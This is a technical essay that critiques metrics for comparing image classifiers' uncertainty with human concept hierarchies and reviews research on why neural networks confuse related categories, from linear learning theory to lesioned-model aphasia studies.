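A high abstraction match seems to show that the model's uncertainty follows the human graph. However, almost any graph will remove some of it. The reason is the chain rule of entropy, which splits uncertainty about the class into two parts:

$$H(\text{classes})=H(\text{groups})+\sum_g P_g\,H(\text{classes within }g)$$

Here $P_g$ is the total probability of group $g$, and the last entropy uses the probabilities of the group's members, rescaled to add up to one. The uncertainty about the class equals the uncertainty about the group plus the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew the group. *On Uncertainty of Dynamic Systems via State Aggregation Coarse-Graining and State Decomposition* (2022) uses this rule to prove that merging outcomes never raises entropy. The final term can't be negative, because neither $P_g$ nor an entropy can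 be negative.

That final term is the abstraction match for a single input. In the shark example, the fish group contributes nothing because shark is the only fish with any probability. Aquatic mammals have a total probability of 0.4, split evenly between two classes, so they contribute 0.4 × 0.69 = 0.28. Match is zero only when no group has more than one class with any probability. A softmax gives every class some probability, so match is not exactly zero in practice.

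The argument requires every class to have one parent and to sit at the same level of the graph. Otherwise entropy can rise from one level to the next one up. Boggust and colleagues define a concept's level by the longest path from it to the top. Suppose all the classes in a taxonomy are at the same level, and a biologist then divides cod into Atlantic and Pacific cod. Those two are now the only concepts at the lowest level. If a model gives 60% to oak and 40% to palm, the lowest level has no probability and an entropy of 0, while the level above has an entropy of 0.67, so the match is negative. A simple fix is to add placeholder concepts beneath the shorter branches so that every class reaches the bottom.

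On an even tree like CIFAR-100's, a shuffled taxonomy earns some match too. The amount depends on how many classes share the probability. This table gives the average share of entropy that 20 random groups of five would remove:

| Classes sharing the probability equally | Entropy over classes | Average share removed by random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 4% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 100 | 4.61 | 35% |

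In the bottom row, the model has learned nothing about the image, yet grouping the classes removes more than a third of its uncertainty. Every way of grouping the classes in fives, including the human one, gives the same reduction, because the entropy always falls from ln 100 to ln 20.

A match of 30% could therefore be impressive for images where the model usually divides its probability between two classes. For images where it spreads its probability over nearly all the classes, random groups would do slightly better.

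A baseline would solve this problem. The analyst shuffles the class names, as in the permutation test, and computes the match again from the same probabilities. Repeating this gives an average chance score $M_0$, which the analyst can subtract:

$$\text{adjusted match}=\frac{M-M_0}{\bar H-M_0}$$

where $\bar H$ is the average entropy over classes. The result is 1 if grouping removes all the uncertainty and 0 if it removes as much as random groups would. Boggust and colleagues report no shuffled graph in the paper, and the guide to the code that Boggust and colleagues published doesn't mention one. Their high scores would probably survive the correction, but it could change how we read their low ones.

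The chain rule also means that coarser groups always match at least as well as the finer ones they combine. Merging all 20 groups into one would give every model a perfect score. Comparing graphs is therefore fair only if their groups match in number and approximate size, or if each graph has its own baseline.

### Finding the concepts that share probability

Abstraction match shows how much uncertainty remains after grouping, but it doesn't show which concepts are responsible. Concept co-confusion does this for pairs. For concepts $k$ and $l$ it is

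$$C(k,l)=\frac{\sum_i H(v_{ik},v_{il})}{\sum_i H(0.5,\,0.5)}$$

The sums run over all inputs. Values of 0.6 and 0.4 score 0.97 on a single input, while 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.47. The measure works at any level, so an analyst can compare two species or two whole groups. Unrelated concepts with a high score are the interesting ones, because the model may treat them as similar when people don't.

As printed, the formula can give a score above 1, although its denominator looks like a maximum, which suggests a range of 0 to 1. The values of two concepts need not add up to 1, since other concepts may account for the rest, and $-v\ln v$ is largest when $v$ is about 0.37. Two concepts with values of 0.37 each therefore have a combined entropy of 0.74, more than the 0.69 they would have with values of 0.5 each, and score 1.06.

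An excess of 6% would hardly matter, but the same feature of the formula causes a more serious problem. It can give a substantial score to a pair even when the model gives one of the two concepts no probability at all. For the image with 60% on oak and 20% each on maple and palm, these are the scores under the printed formula and under two alternatives:

| Pair | Values | As printed | Rescaled to add up to one | Rescaled, then multiplied by the pair's total |
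|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak and maple | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Maple and palm | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Oak and shark | 0.6, 0 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |

The printed formula gives oak and shark a score of 0.44, although the model gave shark zero probability. Rescaling each pair's probabilities to sum to 1 fixes this and stops the score from exceeding 1. But two concepts with a probability of one in a million each would then score a perfect 1. Multiplying the score by the pair's total probability before rescaling fixes that too. By the chain rule, the result is the entropy that would disappear if the two concepts were merged, divided by ln 2 (about 0.69).

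One remark in the paper suggests that its results may use rescaled values. Boggust and colleagues write that a concept and its ancestor will by definition have high co-confusion, but this is often false under the printed formula. When a model is certain of oak, for example, oak and tree both have a value of 1, and the score is 0 because $\ln 1$ is 0. Rescaling changes both values to 0.5 and the score to 1. Some standard software rescales automatically, including the entropy function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, so two people who implement the formula could easily get different numbers. Anyone who reports co-confusion should state whether they rescaled the values.

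The remaining metric, subgraph preference, compares two parts of the graph, $a$ and $b$. It is the share of inputs for which the highest value in $a$ exceeds the highest value in $b$:

$$P(a,b)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{k\in a}v_{ik}>\max_{k\in b}v_{ik}\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 when it is false. For example, over a set of tree images, the metric could show how often the plant side of a taxonomy beats the animal side. The researchers use it mainly to test whether language models favour specific answers over general ones.

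The outcome can depend on whether the analyst adds up the probabilities first. If three plants have 0.2 each and one animal has 0.4, the animal side wins on the original probabilities, but the plant side wins after step 4, with 0.6. The metric also counts a narrow win as much as a large one.

### What the method found on CIFAR-100

Boggust and colleagues applied the method to ResNet20, a small image network with 20 layers. They trained it on CIFAR-100 for 200 passes through the training images, which they randomly cropped and flipped. They then computed a fitted graph for each of the 10,000 test images. The network labelled 67.7% of the test images correctly.

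They first counted how many concepts shared the probability on each image. On nearly half of the images, the network settled on a single class or a single group, and these images accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. On almost a quarter of the images, the probability was spread over at least four separate concepts, and these accounted for half of the mistakes. Since the network got 32.3% of all images wrong, we can work out roughly how often it erred in each case:

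| How the probability was spread | Share of images | Share of mistakes | Approximate error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class or one group | nearly 50% | 18% | 12% |
| Four or more separate concepts | almost 25% | 50% | 65% |
| Everything else | about 25% | about 32% | 40% |

The researchers conclude that most of the network's mistakes are not harmless confusions between close relatives, but this depends on a strict standard for when a mistake counts as settled. If the network gives 50% to maple, 30% to oak and 10% each to shark and bus for an image of an oak, the mistake doesn't count as settled because the probability covers three groups. Yet the network's answer is still a tree, so by taxonomic distance it would be the mildest mistake possible. This may be why the earlier version of the paper could report that 76% of errors on trees disappear at "tree". The 18% is also not a count of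 harmless errors, because a network can settle on the wrong group.

The researchers count the concepts with a probability above zero. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so the count depends on the cutoff below which small probabilities are rounded to zero.

How much the graph contributes here is also unclear. Images on which a network spreads its probability widely are usually the ones it gets wrong, and the entropy over classes would show this without any grouping. In the 2024 version, several classes from one group share the probability in 15.5% of images. If both versions used the same cutoff, the network settled on a single class in about a third of all images, and for those the groups make no difference. A test of whether the graph adds something would compare images with the same class-level entropy and check whether the network errs less often when the uncertainty lies within one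 group. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

The results for individual groups are more informative. On images of babies, boys, girls, men and women, grouping the classes as "people" removed 74% of the network's uncertainty, and "tree" also removed a large share. Random groups would remove only 35% even if the network spread its probability evenly over all 100 classes, so chance does not plausibly explain the 74%.

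Boggust and colleagues take this to mean that the network has learned the abstraction "people". The result fits equally well with the weaker reading that the network has trouble telling the five classes apart but easily separates them from everything else. A boy and a girl look much alike at 32 by 32 pixels, and even a person might struggle to tell them apart. The finding does add information to the accuracy for each class, because it shows that most of the network's uncertainty about an image of a boy is over which kind of person is in it.

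Moving up to groups such as "medium mammals", "non-insect invertebrates" and "vehicles 2" did not resolve the network's uncertainty. The researchers attributed this partly to the groups themselves. Size and method of reproduction are real biological properties, but a network could hardly learn them from tiny photographs.

The two vehicle groups have a different problem. CIFAR-100 puts exactly five classes in each group, so it splits vehicles arbitrarily, with buses in one group and streetcars in the other. When the researchers searched for images on which the network divided its probability between two groups, they found some divided between the two vehicle groups. A low match for "vehicles 2" is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks a concept of a vehicle.

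Merging the two vehicle groups can't lower the match, so checking whether the match improves isn't a fair test. A fairer test would compare this merger with all 190 ways of merging two of the 20 groups. If the network has a general concept of a vehicle, or at least confuses vehicles with one another, this merger should remove more uncertainty than most others.

The shark and whale image is a harder case because the human groups make sense. Sharks are fish, and whales and dolphins are mammals, but the features that separate them, such as gills and blowholes, are barely visible in a small photograph. Boggust and colleagues suggest that someone who needs a network that follows biological categories could train it on images or other data that show the difference. If only appearance matters, they suggest replacing the graph with one based on visual similarity, where all three might be "large ocean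 animals". In that graph, the entropy in the shark example would fall from 0.95 to 0, rather than to 0.67.

The second response is reasonable for describing the network but risky for testing whether its concepts are human-like. If an analyst keeps revising the graph to fit the network's confusions, the two will match very well even if the graph no longer reflects human concepts. The analyst would have to justify the revised graph with something other than those confusions, such as people's judgments of which animals look alike, and then test it on new images.

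### Confidence, calibration and the choice of graph

Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that their method reveals little when a model is confident and correct. If a model assigns 100% probability to oak, the entropy is 0 at both levels, so the match is 0 and the percentage of entropy removed is undefined (0 divided by 0). The method therefore could not distinguish between two networks that were always correct and certain, however differently they organised their concepts.

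The problem becomes more serious as models improve. A model that gives 98% to oak and 1% each to maple and palm has an entropy of 0.11 nats, all of which disappears at "tree". Its match is therefore 0.11, compared with 0.95 for the model that split its probability 60/20/20, although both confine their uncertainty to trees. Percentages avoid this, since both models score 100%, but a percentage computed from totals can be misleading when entropy varies between images. Suppose the entropy falls from 1.00 to 0 on one image and stays at 0.10 on another. The total falls by 91%, while the average of the two percentages is 50%, because the total mostly reflects the images with high initial entropy.

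The researchers suggest looking at a model's internal representations instead, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did when they compared networks with human similarity judgments. That would also work for confident answers, but unlike abstraction alignment, it requires access to the model's internals.

A further difficulty is that the scores depend on how the model scales its probabilities. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%. Many networks are not, and a common correction is to divide the raw scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. Neither changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays exactly the same, but abstraction match does not. This is what happens to the shark example:

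| Temperature | Shark | Whale | Dolphin | Entropy over classes | Entropy over groups | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 21% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.06 | 0.69 | 35% |

The group-level answer can change too. At a temperature of 2, fish has 0.46 and aquatic mammals have 0.54, so the model's top group is aquatic mammals even though its top class is still shark.

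Boggust and colleagues deliberately leave the probabilities as they are. They argue that a model's uncertainty reflects the boundaries of its concepts, whether it comes from too little training data or from images that people would also find ambiguous. That is a fair account of where the uncertainty comes from, but it doesn't deal with scale, because changing the temperature alters the score without changing anything the model has learned about sharks. This matters most when comparing models, which may be overconfident to different degrees. A careful comparison would calibrate each model on separate images, then check that the ranking holds at several temperatures. The shuffled baseline has to use the same temperature, since flatter probabilities raise the chance score too.

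The last limitation is that the method needs a formal graph of concepts, which many fields don't have. Existing graphs also have gaps. WordNet, the lexical database, places Patagonia in Chile but omits many towns, such as Coyhaique. If a language model gives half its probability to a missing town, that half is left out of the graph, so the values at each level no longer add up to one. The entropies then describe only the answers that WordNet includes.

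Even a complete graph gives only one view of its subject. Boggust and colleagues note that doctors develop their own ways of grouping diseases through training and experience, so a model could match an official classification but not the groupings used by the doctor relying on it. They also worry that formal graphs favour knowledge that is easy to write down, and people whose knowledge has already become the standard. Their graphs leave out the degrees of membership that Rosch found in human categories. They suggest weighting each link by how typical the member is, but have not tried it.

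The evidence that the method is useful is limited. The CIFAR-100 results cover one network and one image dataset. The researchers also interviewed seven experts, who used the software to examine language models or audit hospital records and found patterns they considered worth investigating. The study was exploratory and did not compare abstraction alignment with any other way of analysing a model, so it leaves open whether an analyst would learn more from the fitted graphs than from an ordinary confusion matrix with its classes sorted by group.

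## Why trained networks come to confuse related things

Ordinary classifiers are trained on a flat list of names, with nothing to indicate that oaks and palms are both trees, yet many of their mistakes confuse one tree with another. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) offers an explanation of how this can happen. In this theory, a network that learns about things in a hierarchy picks up the broadest distinctions first. A network that can already separate animals from plants, but not yet canaries from salmon, will confuse canaries with salmon but not with oaks.

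### Why broad distinctions come first

The theory describes a network that receives the identity of an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as whether it can fly. The network has one hidden layer of artificial neurons between input and output. It is linear, so each layer only multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds up the results. After each example, training changes the weights slightly to reduce the squared error of the predictions.

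The training data amount to a table $Y$ of which items have which properties. We can write any such table as a sum of simple patterns:

$$Y=\sum_k s_k\,u_k v_k^{T}$$

Each pattern pairs a contrast between items ($v_k$) with a contrast between properties ($u_k$). For example, one pattern might contrast animals with plants, and moving with having roots. The vectors all have length 1, and those of different patterns are at right angles. The pattern's singular value, $s_k$, measures how strongly the pattern is present in the table. It is large when many items and properties follow the pattern, so broad distinctions usually have larger singular values than fine ones.

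Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for a network whose weights start small and change slowly. Such a network learns each pattern separately, and the strength of pattern $k$ in its predictions after time $t$ is

$$a_k(t)=\frac{s_k\,e^{2s_kt/\tau}}{e^{2s_kt/\tau}-1+s_k/a_0}$$

where $a_0$ is a tiny starting strength and $\tau$ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. The curve is S-shaped. It stays near zero for a while, then climbs quickly and levels off at $s_k$. If learning starts at a strength of $\varepsilon$ and counts as finished within $\varepsilon$ of $s_k$, it takes about

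$$t_k\approx\frac{\tau}{s_k}\ln\frac{s_k}{\varepsilon}$$

A pattern with twice the singular value therefore takes roughly half as long to learn.

This ordering depends on the network having two layers of weights. Each layer strengthens a pattern in proportion to how strongly the other layer already represents it, so learning is slow at first and then accelerates. A network with a single layer of weights learns all the patterns at the same rate, and its learning time, $\tau\ln(s_k/\varepsilon)$, hardly depends on the singular value $s_k$.

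### Two animals and two plants

A small example shows what this means for confusions. It uses a table from the researchers' own simulations, with one property for each node of the tree, including the top:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
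| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To find the singular values, we count how many properties each pair of items shares. An item shares three with itself, two with its sibling and one with each item in the other group:

$$Y^{T}Y=\begin{bmatrix}3&2&1&1\\2&3&1&1\\1&1&3&2\\1&1&2&3\end{bmatrix}$$

This matrix multiplies the vector $(1,1,1,1)$, which treats all four items alike, by 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. It multiplies $(1,1,-1,-1)$, which sets animals against plants, by 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. It multiplies the contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each by 3 − 2 = 1. The singular values are the square roots of these numbers, √7 (2.65), √3 (1.73), 1 and 1. The simulations multiply every entry of the table by the same constant, which changes the pace of learning but not the order.

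With a starting strength of 0.0001, the learning curve gives these results:

| Time (in units of $\tau$) | What all four share | Animals against plants | Canary against salmon, oak against rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 93% learned | 19% | 1% |
| 3.5 | 100% | 91% | 10% |
| 6.0 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Around time 3.5, the network has nearly learned the contrast between animals and plants but has barely begun to learn finer contrasts. If it had learned only the two strongest patterns, and learned them completely, its predictions for each item would be the averages for that item's group. For both canary and salmon, it would predict 1 for "grows" and "moves", ½ for "flies" and "swims", and 0 for everything else.

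This network predicts properties, so to get confusions we need a rule that turns them into a name. A natural one is to choose the item whose true properties are closest to the prediction. For a canary, the squared distance is 0.5 to canary, 0.5 to salmon, and 3.5 to both oak and rose. The network can only guess between canary and salmon, and it never answers "oak" or "rose". The same happens with the two plants. If the network breaks ties at random, its errors develop like this:

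| Patterns learned | Accuracy | Errors within the group | Mistake severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 25% | 33% | 1.67 |
| The same, plus animals against plants | 50% | 100% | 1.00 |
| All four patterns | 100% | no errors | undefined |

The errors go from chance to a perfect match with the taxonomy, although nobody gave the network a taxonomy.

A partly trained network also makes false predictions about single properties. Its prediction that a salmon can fly is 0.25 when it has learned only what all four items share. The prediction rises to 0.5 once the network separates animals from plants, and falls to 0 when it learns to tell canaries from salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare this error to young children's belief that worms have bones.

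The result also holds for much larger hierarchies. The researchers modelled properties that pass down a tree and occasionally change along a branch, and proved that the singular values shrink with each level down the tree. The time needed to learn a level grows roughly with the square root of the number of categories at that level.

On some data, though, a network learns fine contrasts before broad ones. Suppose canary and salmon were opposites on most properties, with a similarity of −1 instead of 2, the same were true of oak and rose, and every animal had a similarity of 0 to every plant. The two fine contrasts would then have singular values of 2 and the other two patterns √2, so the network would learn the fine contrasts first. Saxe and colleagues suggest that structure of this kind could explain why people learn names fastest at the middle, "basic" level, such as "bird", whereas their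 theory predicts that the broadest level is always learned first on an ordinary hierarchy.

Real networks are not linear, but the formula works well where it applies. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), which develops a theory for nonlinear networks, tested the linear version on a similar set of plants and animals and found that it matched actual training almost exactly.

### Blocks in the confusion matrices of image networks

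Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, looked for hierarchy in the errors of publicly available image networks. They built confusion matrices for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet competition and reordered the rows and columns to put classes with similar confusions next to each other. Two large blocks along the diagonal, natural objects and artifacts, contained more than 98% of the errors. If errors were spread evenly, two blocks of equal size would contain only about half of them. Smaller blocks inside the two large ones captured most of the remaining structure.

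The researchers found the same grouping when they arranged the classes by WordNet instead, so the blocks are not just a product of the reordering.

They also followed AlexNet, an early image network, through training, and its confusions developed in the order the theory predicts. Its errors were spread evenly at the start, but the major blocks were visible after one pass through the training images. Subgroups emerged during the next pass, and by the end most confusions were within narrow groups.

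Accuracy on broad groups is always at least as high as accuracy on the classes inside them, so a high early score for "animal" doesn't prove that the network learned that category first. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) therefore compares accuracy at each stage of training with the final accuracy at the same level. For ResNet-50, a more recent image network, most of the improvement on broader categories came within about the first 10 to 20 of 200 passes through the training data.

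Alsallakh and colleagues found a similar progression across the layers of a network. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer. Early layers could separate broad groups almost as well as the final layer, but fine distinctions needed deeper layers. The theory doesn't predict this progression, because both layers of weights in the linear network learn a pattern at the same time.

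A bigger difference between the theory and these networks is where the similarity comes from. In the four-item example, the inputs have nothing in common, and the items are similar because they share output properties, as canaries and salmon do. An image classifier's outputs are separate names, so the similarity has to come from the pictures, which may simply look alike. The theory therefore shows how block-shaped confusions could arise in image networks, but it doesn't prove that they arise this way.

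### The same order in language models

Language models fit the theory more closely because they learn to predict the next word, and related phrases share many possible next words. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) analysed a table of which words can follow which phrases. In a small set of sentences about organisms, the strongest pattern separated animals from plants, and the next strongest separated mammals from other animals.

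They then trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and made confusion matrices during training. Each class was a set of words that could complete a phrase. By the 20th pass through the data, the model distinguished phrases about animals from phrases about plants. It learned finer classes, such as things that live in water, between the 40th and 200th passes.

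The proof that learning time is proportional to $1/s_k$ assumes a squared-error loss, but language models normally use a different one. In the more realistic text of children's stories and Wikipedia articles, single patterns also had no clear meaning, and combinations of five to seven mostly picked out grammatical groups, such as past-tense verbs. A language model's broadest distinctions may therefore have little to do with a taxonomy of things.

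Differences in class frequency can produce the same pattern of confusions as a hierarchy. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a model on two common classes and two rare ones. The model first learned to separate the common classes, then gradually recognised the rare ones, and only later stopped confusing the rare ones with each other. Until then, the rare classes would look closely related in a confusion matrix only because the model had seen few examples of either.

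Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained a transformer on an artificial language with three levels of word category. Judging by plots of its internal word representations, it had learned the broadest categories by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the finest by step 134,000.

*Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, on real English. Verbs like "give" and verbs like "go" can both take "to", but "to" usually introduces a recipient after "give" and a place after "go". The model began to distinguish these two classes of verb 50 training steps before it began to distinguish verbs within a class. For another pair of classes, it began to make both distinctions at the same time.

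For comparison, Jian and Manning counted which words appeared with each verb in growing amounts of text. In these counts, the peculiarities of individual verbs showed up before the difference between the classes. The broad-first order therefore depends on how the network learns as well as on the text, just as the theory's two-layer network learns differently from its single-layer one.

### How the distinctions break down

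A system can also lose fine distinctions and keep only the broad ones. This happens to people with semantic dementia, a disease in which the front of the temporal lobes wastes away and knowledge of words and objects fades. Elizabeth Warrington described three probable cases in 1975. According to *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*, these patients lost specific features of meaning before general ones.

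Their naming errors resemble those of a half-trained network. *Frontotemporal dementias* describes patients who can name a cat and a horse but call a tiger "cat" and a zebra "horse", or call either one "animal". Word frequency may explain some of this, since "horse" is a more common word than "zebra". *Primary Progressive Aphasia Treatment* notes that patients find rare, specific words harder than common, generic ones at every stage of the disease.

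It is also unclear how far these errors reflect lost concepts. *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* found that naming problems were linked to damage at the tip of the temporal lobe, while trouble understanding words was more closely linked to damage further back. It concludes that damage to the left anterior temporal lobe can impair naming without removing the concept, so a patient who calls a zebra a horse may still know the difference.

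Jarvis, Klar and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia*, simulated the disease in a linear network like the one in the theory. They trained it on a hierarchy of objects and then deleted hidden neurons step by step. In one version they retrained the network for 200 passes after each deletion, and in the other they left it alone. They also repeated the experiment with a nonlinear hidden layer. These are the errors, as a percentage of a naive model's error:

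| Hidden layer | Retraining | Broadest features | Finest features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 58.3% | 79.9% |
| Linear | 200 passes | 0% | 62.5% |
| Nonlinear | None | 51.5% | 84.5% |
| Nonlinear | 200 passes | 2.8% | 62.5% |

The researchers conclude that damage alone harms every level at once, and that fine distinctions fail first only if the network is then retrained. Their figures show a less sharp contrast, because the finest features did worse than broader ones even without retraining. But only the retrained networks kept the broad features almost intact.

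The theory suggests why retraining has this effect. A linear network with two hidden neurons can represent only two patterns, and retraining will favour those with the largest singular values. In the four-item example, the damaged network would return to its state halfway through training, when it confused canaries with salmon but never with oaks. The simulation shows that relearning could produce the errors of semantic dementia, but it doesn't show that this happens in patients.

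Other researchers have damaged full-sized models and compared them with people who have aphasia, a loss of language, after a stroke. Post-stroke aphasia is a different condition from semantic dementia, and its errors often involve the sounds of words. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, gave 175 pictures from a standard naming test to LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes images and answers in words. They added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time, testing 4,000 combinations of layer, amount of noise and share of the layer affected.

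They sorted the answers into seven categories. For a picture of a butterfly, "moth" is a semantic error, "buttercup" is a sound-alike (formal) error, and "dragonfly" is a mixture of both. For 79.5% of 278 patients, at least one setting of the noise reproduced the number of answers in all seven categories, to within the variation expected when a person retakes the test. For 97.8%, at least one setting reproduced six or more. With so many settings, some would match by luck, but comparison with the researchers' random baselines showed that luck did not explain the result. The model's main failure was that it made far fewer sound-alike errors than the patients did.

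A model can make as many semantic errors as a patient but make them on different pictures. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared a damaged LLaVA model with 88 patients picture by picture, using eight categories. Pictures that were hard for patients tended to be hard for the model too, with a rank correlation of 0.50 for correct answers. The correlation for semantic errors was weak but statistically significant, at 0.32. The correlations for sound-alike errors (0.11) and invented words unrelated to the target (0.08) were not significant.

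The researchers had predicted these two failures, because LLaVA has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word. They also found that, excluding failures to answer, the most frequent type of error never matched between patients and model. Neither study compared the wrong words themselves. If a patient calls a butterfly a moth and the model calls it a spider, both errors count as semantic, but that match is weak evidence that they organise insects in the same way.

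LLaVA's errors also became less related to the target as the damage increased, without any retraining. Its probabilities were concentrated on a few words when it made semantic errors, more evenly spread when it gave unrelated words, and nearly even when it produced invented ones. This is compatible with the claim by Jarvis and colleagues, which covers only networks that output a raw value for each feature. LLaVA must output a word, and a little noise is enough to push a close competitor past the right answer, while a distant competitor needs much more noise.

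### Hierarchy without a human way of learning

The same reasoning applies even to a program that only stores the table of four items, adds random noise to an item's properties, and names the item that fits best. Canary and salmon differ on two properties, while canary and oak differ on four. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a noisy canary will fit salmon better than canary about 8% of the time, and oak better than canary about 2% of the time. The program's confusions follow the taxonomy, although it has learned nothing and has no concept of an animal.

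Learning in stages makes the effect much stronger. At time 3.5 in the example, the two-layer network's predictions for canary and oak are about 11 times as far apart as those for canary and salmon. In the finished table, the ratio is only 1.4. Strongly hierarchical confusions can therefore be a sign that training stopped early, and they may weaken as a model improves.

In both cases, the hierarchy comes from the data. Saxe and colleagues also applied their theory to items arranged in rings, grids and ordered lists, and the network learned those structures just as readily. It also learned distinctions that cut across a hierarchy, such as that between male and female. Confusions that follow a taxonomy are therefore good evidence that the training data contained something like that taxonomy and that the model learned it, but they don't show that the model learned it the way people do.

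Researchers disagree about whether people learn general categories or specific ones first. Infants seem to draw broad distinctions before fine ones, but some researchers believe that children learn grammar from the bottom up, starting with individual words and phrases. Others believe that children start with abstract categories, and influential versions of this view hold that these categories are innate. Jian and Manning point out that GPT-2 fits neither account fully, since it learned abstract categories early but learned them from text.

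Saxe and colleagues also show that networks with identical confusions can have different internal representations. They trained pairs of networks whose outputs matched on every item. When the networks started from small random weights, both represented the items with almost the same pattern of similarities, but when they started from large weights, the patterns differed.

A network can closely match people's judgments of similarity without learning the way children do, even when it is trained with only a few labels. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compared a network trained to sort images into eight classes with one trained on 1,000. The eight-class network came closer to human similarity judgments for over 80% of 1,854 kinds of object.

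## Whether image classifiers confuse what is related or what looks alike

Alsallakh and colleagues found that image networks mostly confuse natural objects with each other and artifacts with each other. This could mean that the networks group things by kind. But members of a taxonomic group also tend to look alike (a trout looks more like a carp than like an oak), so a network that had learned only about appearance would make many of the same mistakes.

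To separate the two explanations, we need pairs of classes for which kind and appearance disagree:

| | Look alike | Look different |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related | Maple and oak | Orchid and sunflower |
| Distantly related | Shark and dolphin | Oak and bus |

Whether a model groups things by kind or by appearance, it should often confuse maples with oaks and hardly ever confuse oaks with buses. But a model that groups by kind should confuse orchids with sunflowers more than sharks with dolphins, and a model that groups by appearance should do the opposite.

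Confusing orchids with sunflowers can be evidence that a model groups images by kind, but labeling both correctly is not much evidence that it doesn't, because a model with a concept of a flower may still tell them apart. Its lower-ranked answers would be more informative. If a model looking at an orchid gives "sunflower" more probability than it gives to other things that look just as unlike an orchid, then kind affects the model's answers even though its first answer is right.

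### Confusions without a neural network

The block pattern appeared before modern image networks. Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010), in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, tested four simpler methods on 9 million ImageNet pictures. The best accuracy on the full set of 10,184 categories was 6.4%, which left many errors to study.

The researchers examined one method's confusions on the 7,404 most specific categories. The method cut each picture into small overlapping patches, matched each patch to one of 1,000 common edge patterns, and counted the patterns in each part of the picture. A separate classifier for each category learned which counts were typical of it. When the researchers arranged the categories in WordNet's order, the confusions formed blocks along the diagonal of the confusion matrix. The two largest blocks roughly matched animals and artifacts,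 and both contained smaller blocks.

This system had no component that could represent the concept of an animal. A clustering algorithm had chosen the edge patterns without using category names, and each category's classifier learned separately. The blocks therefore almost certainly came from similarities in appearance, so similar blocks in a neural network's confusions are weak evidence for anything beyond such similarities.

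Relatedness also predicted how hard a set of categories was to classify. The methods were more than three times as accurate on 200 random categories as on 134 kinds of fungus, which are much closer together in WordNet. The order of difficulty was the same for all four methods, including two that only looked up the most similar stored pictures.

The match with WordNet was far from exact. Confusions between categories that WordNet places far apart produced a fainter pattern of stripes across the whole matrix. Some of these distances are questionable. Deng and colleagues point out, for example, that WordNet puts tuna the food and tuna the fish in different branches.

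In *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet*, Deselaers and Ferrari (2011) compared appearance with relatedness without training a classifier. They described each picture with GIST, a list of 960 numbers that record the direction and scale of edges in each part of the image. For pairs of categories, they compared the average difference in GIST with Jiang and Conrath's distance in WordNet. The further apart two categories were in WordNet, the more their pictures differed on average.

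Some of this difference was in the backgrounds of the pictures. The researchers repeated the comparison on pictures cropped to the object, which were available for 548 categories. In the cropped pictures, visual distance rose quickly among closely related categories and then levelled off, so all distantly related ones looked about equally different. In the full pictures it kept rising, which the researchers attribute to animals and man-made objects appearing in very different surroundings. A classifier that relied on surroundings could therefore distinguish animals from man-made objects without recognising either.

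They also found that the categories a single typical picture represents worst are man-made things defined by their function, such as grates, which come in many forms and on many different objects. Such categories would make a better test than animals, because their members belong together for reasons other than looks.

### Measuring appearance, relatedness and confusion separately

Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, tested each link on its own, using the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. For every pair of classes they computed three things:

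- **Semantic similarity** was the average of five measures based on WordNet.
- **Visual similarity** was the average of several measures that compared each test picture of one class with each test picture of the other. Two used differences between pixels, one used a formula designed to reflect human vision, and one used GIST.
- **Confusion** was how often five small image networks mistook either class for the other.

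They then calculated rank correlations, which compare only the order of the pairs. Their baseline measure was 1 when the two classes were the same and 0 otherwise.

| Link | Correlation | Same-class baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Visual and semantic similarity | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Visual similarity and confusion | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Semantic similarity and confusion | 0.39 | 0.21 |

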